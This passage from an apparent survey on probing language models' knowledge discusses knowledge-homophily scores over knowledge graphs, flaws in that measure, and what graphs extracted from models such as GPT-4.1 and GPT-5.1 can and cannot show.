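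Another way to find weak areas is to start from an existing knowledge graph and ask a model about every link in it. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge*, did this with five graphs, three of general knowledge and two on pharmaceuticals and politics. They turned each triple into a sentence and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 whether it was true. An entity's score K is the share of its triples that the model called true. They then compared each entity v with its neighbors, the entities directly linked to it:

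H(v) = 1 − average of |K(v) − K(u)| over all neighbors u

If an entity scores 0.9 and its two neighbors score 0.8 and 0.6, the differences are 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so H is 0.8. Most entities had an H near 0.8. Entities with more links had higher scores, probably because they appear more often in training text. The effect was weaker in T-REx, where every entity comes from Wikipedia.

Similar scores among neighbors, which the researchers call knowledge homophily, might suggest that a model learns whole regions of a graph together. In T-REx, for instance, a group of countries all scored high, and a group of historical footballers scored low. A follow-up paper, *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), found that real neighbors had more similar scores than randomly chosen entities, and called this an intrinsic property of how models organize knowledge.

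Some of that similarity comes from the measure itself. Two neighbors share at least one triple, and the model's answer to it counts toward both scores. If each has only two triples, half of each score comes from the same answer. Comparing neighbors with randomly chosen entities doesn't remove this problem, because random entities rarely share a triple, but leaving out the shared triples would. Every sentence was also true, so a model that tends to agree with statements would look knowledgeable. Even if the pattern holds under better controls, it could come from neighbors being about equally famous, without any link between them in the weights.

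The pattern is still useful for deciding which facts to check. Sahu and colleagues trained a small network to predict an entity's score from its neighbors, then used it to choose facts that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were likely to lack. On average, the models lacked 61.2% of the chosen facts, compared with 54.4% of facts chosen at random.

### Suitable uses

Extracted graphs work best for broad questions about what a model will state. As in the first GPTKB build, dates in v1.5 show roughly when the model's training data ends. The v1.5 graph has 232 deaths dated 2024, and the monthly numbers drop sharply by June, in line with the cutoff OpenAI gives for GPT-4.1. A few wrong dates hardly affect this pattern.

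Counts are less reliable when they depend on which facts the model includes in its output. Among people with a stated gender, the ratio of women to men is 1.16 to 1 in GPT-4.1's graph and about 1 to 2 in GPT-5.1's. The GPT-4.1 graph gives a gender for only about 22% of its people, so the reversal may reflect differences in when each model states gender. Neither ratio is a reliable measure of how many men and women a model has information about.

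The graphs can also suggest facts and entities that Wikidata lacks, provided that someone checks each one. In the human sample, 5.5% of the triples from GPT-5.1's graph couldn't be confirmed. At that rate, the full graph contains about 2.1 million such triples. Errors are more likely in queries that follow several links. If errors are independent and each link is 94.5% likely to be right, a chain of three links is correct 84% of the time. At GPT-4.1's 75%, it is correct 42% of the time. *LLMPEDIA* likewise describes its encyclopedia as an auditing artifact, not a reference work.

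A fact's absence from an extracted graph is very weak evidence that the model never learned it, because another run, prompt or reasoning setting might bring it out. A company that searches the graph for a dangerous fact or a private person's details and finds nothing therefore can't rule out that the model learned them. Because results can vary between runs, a developer comparing two versions of a model should first crawl one version several times to see how much the graph changes when the model stays the same.
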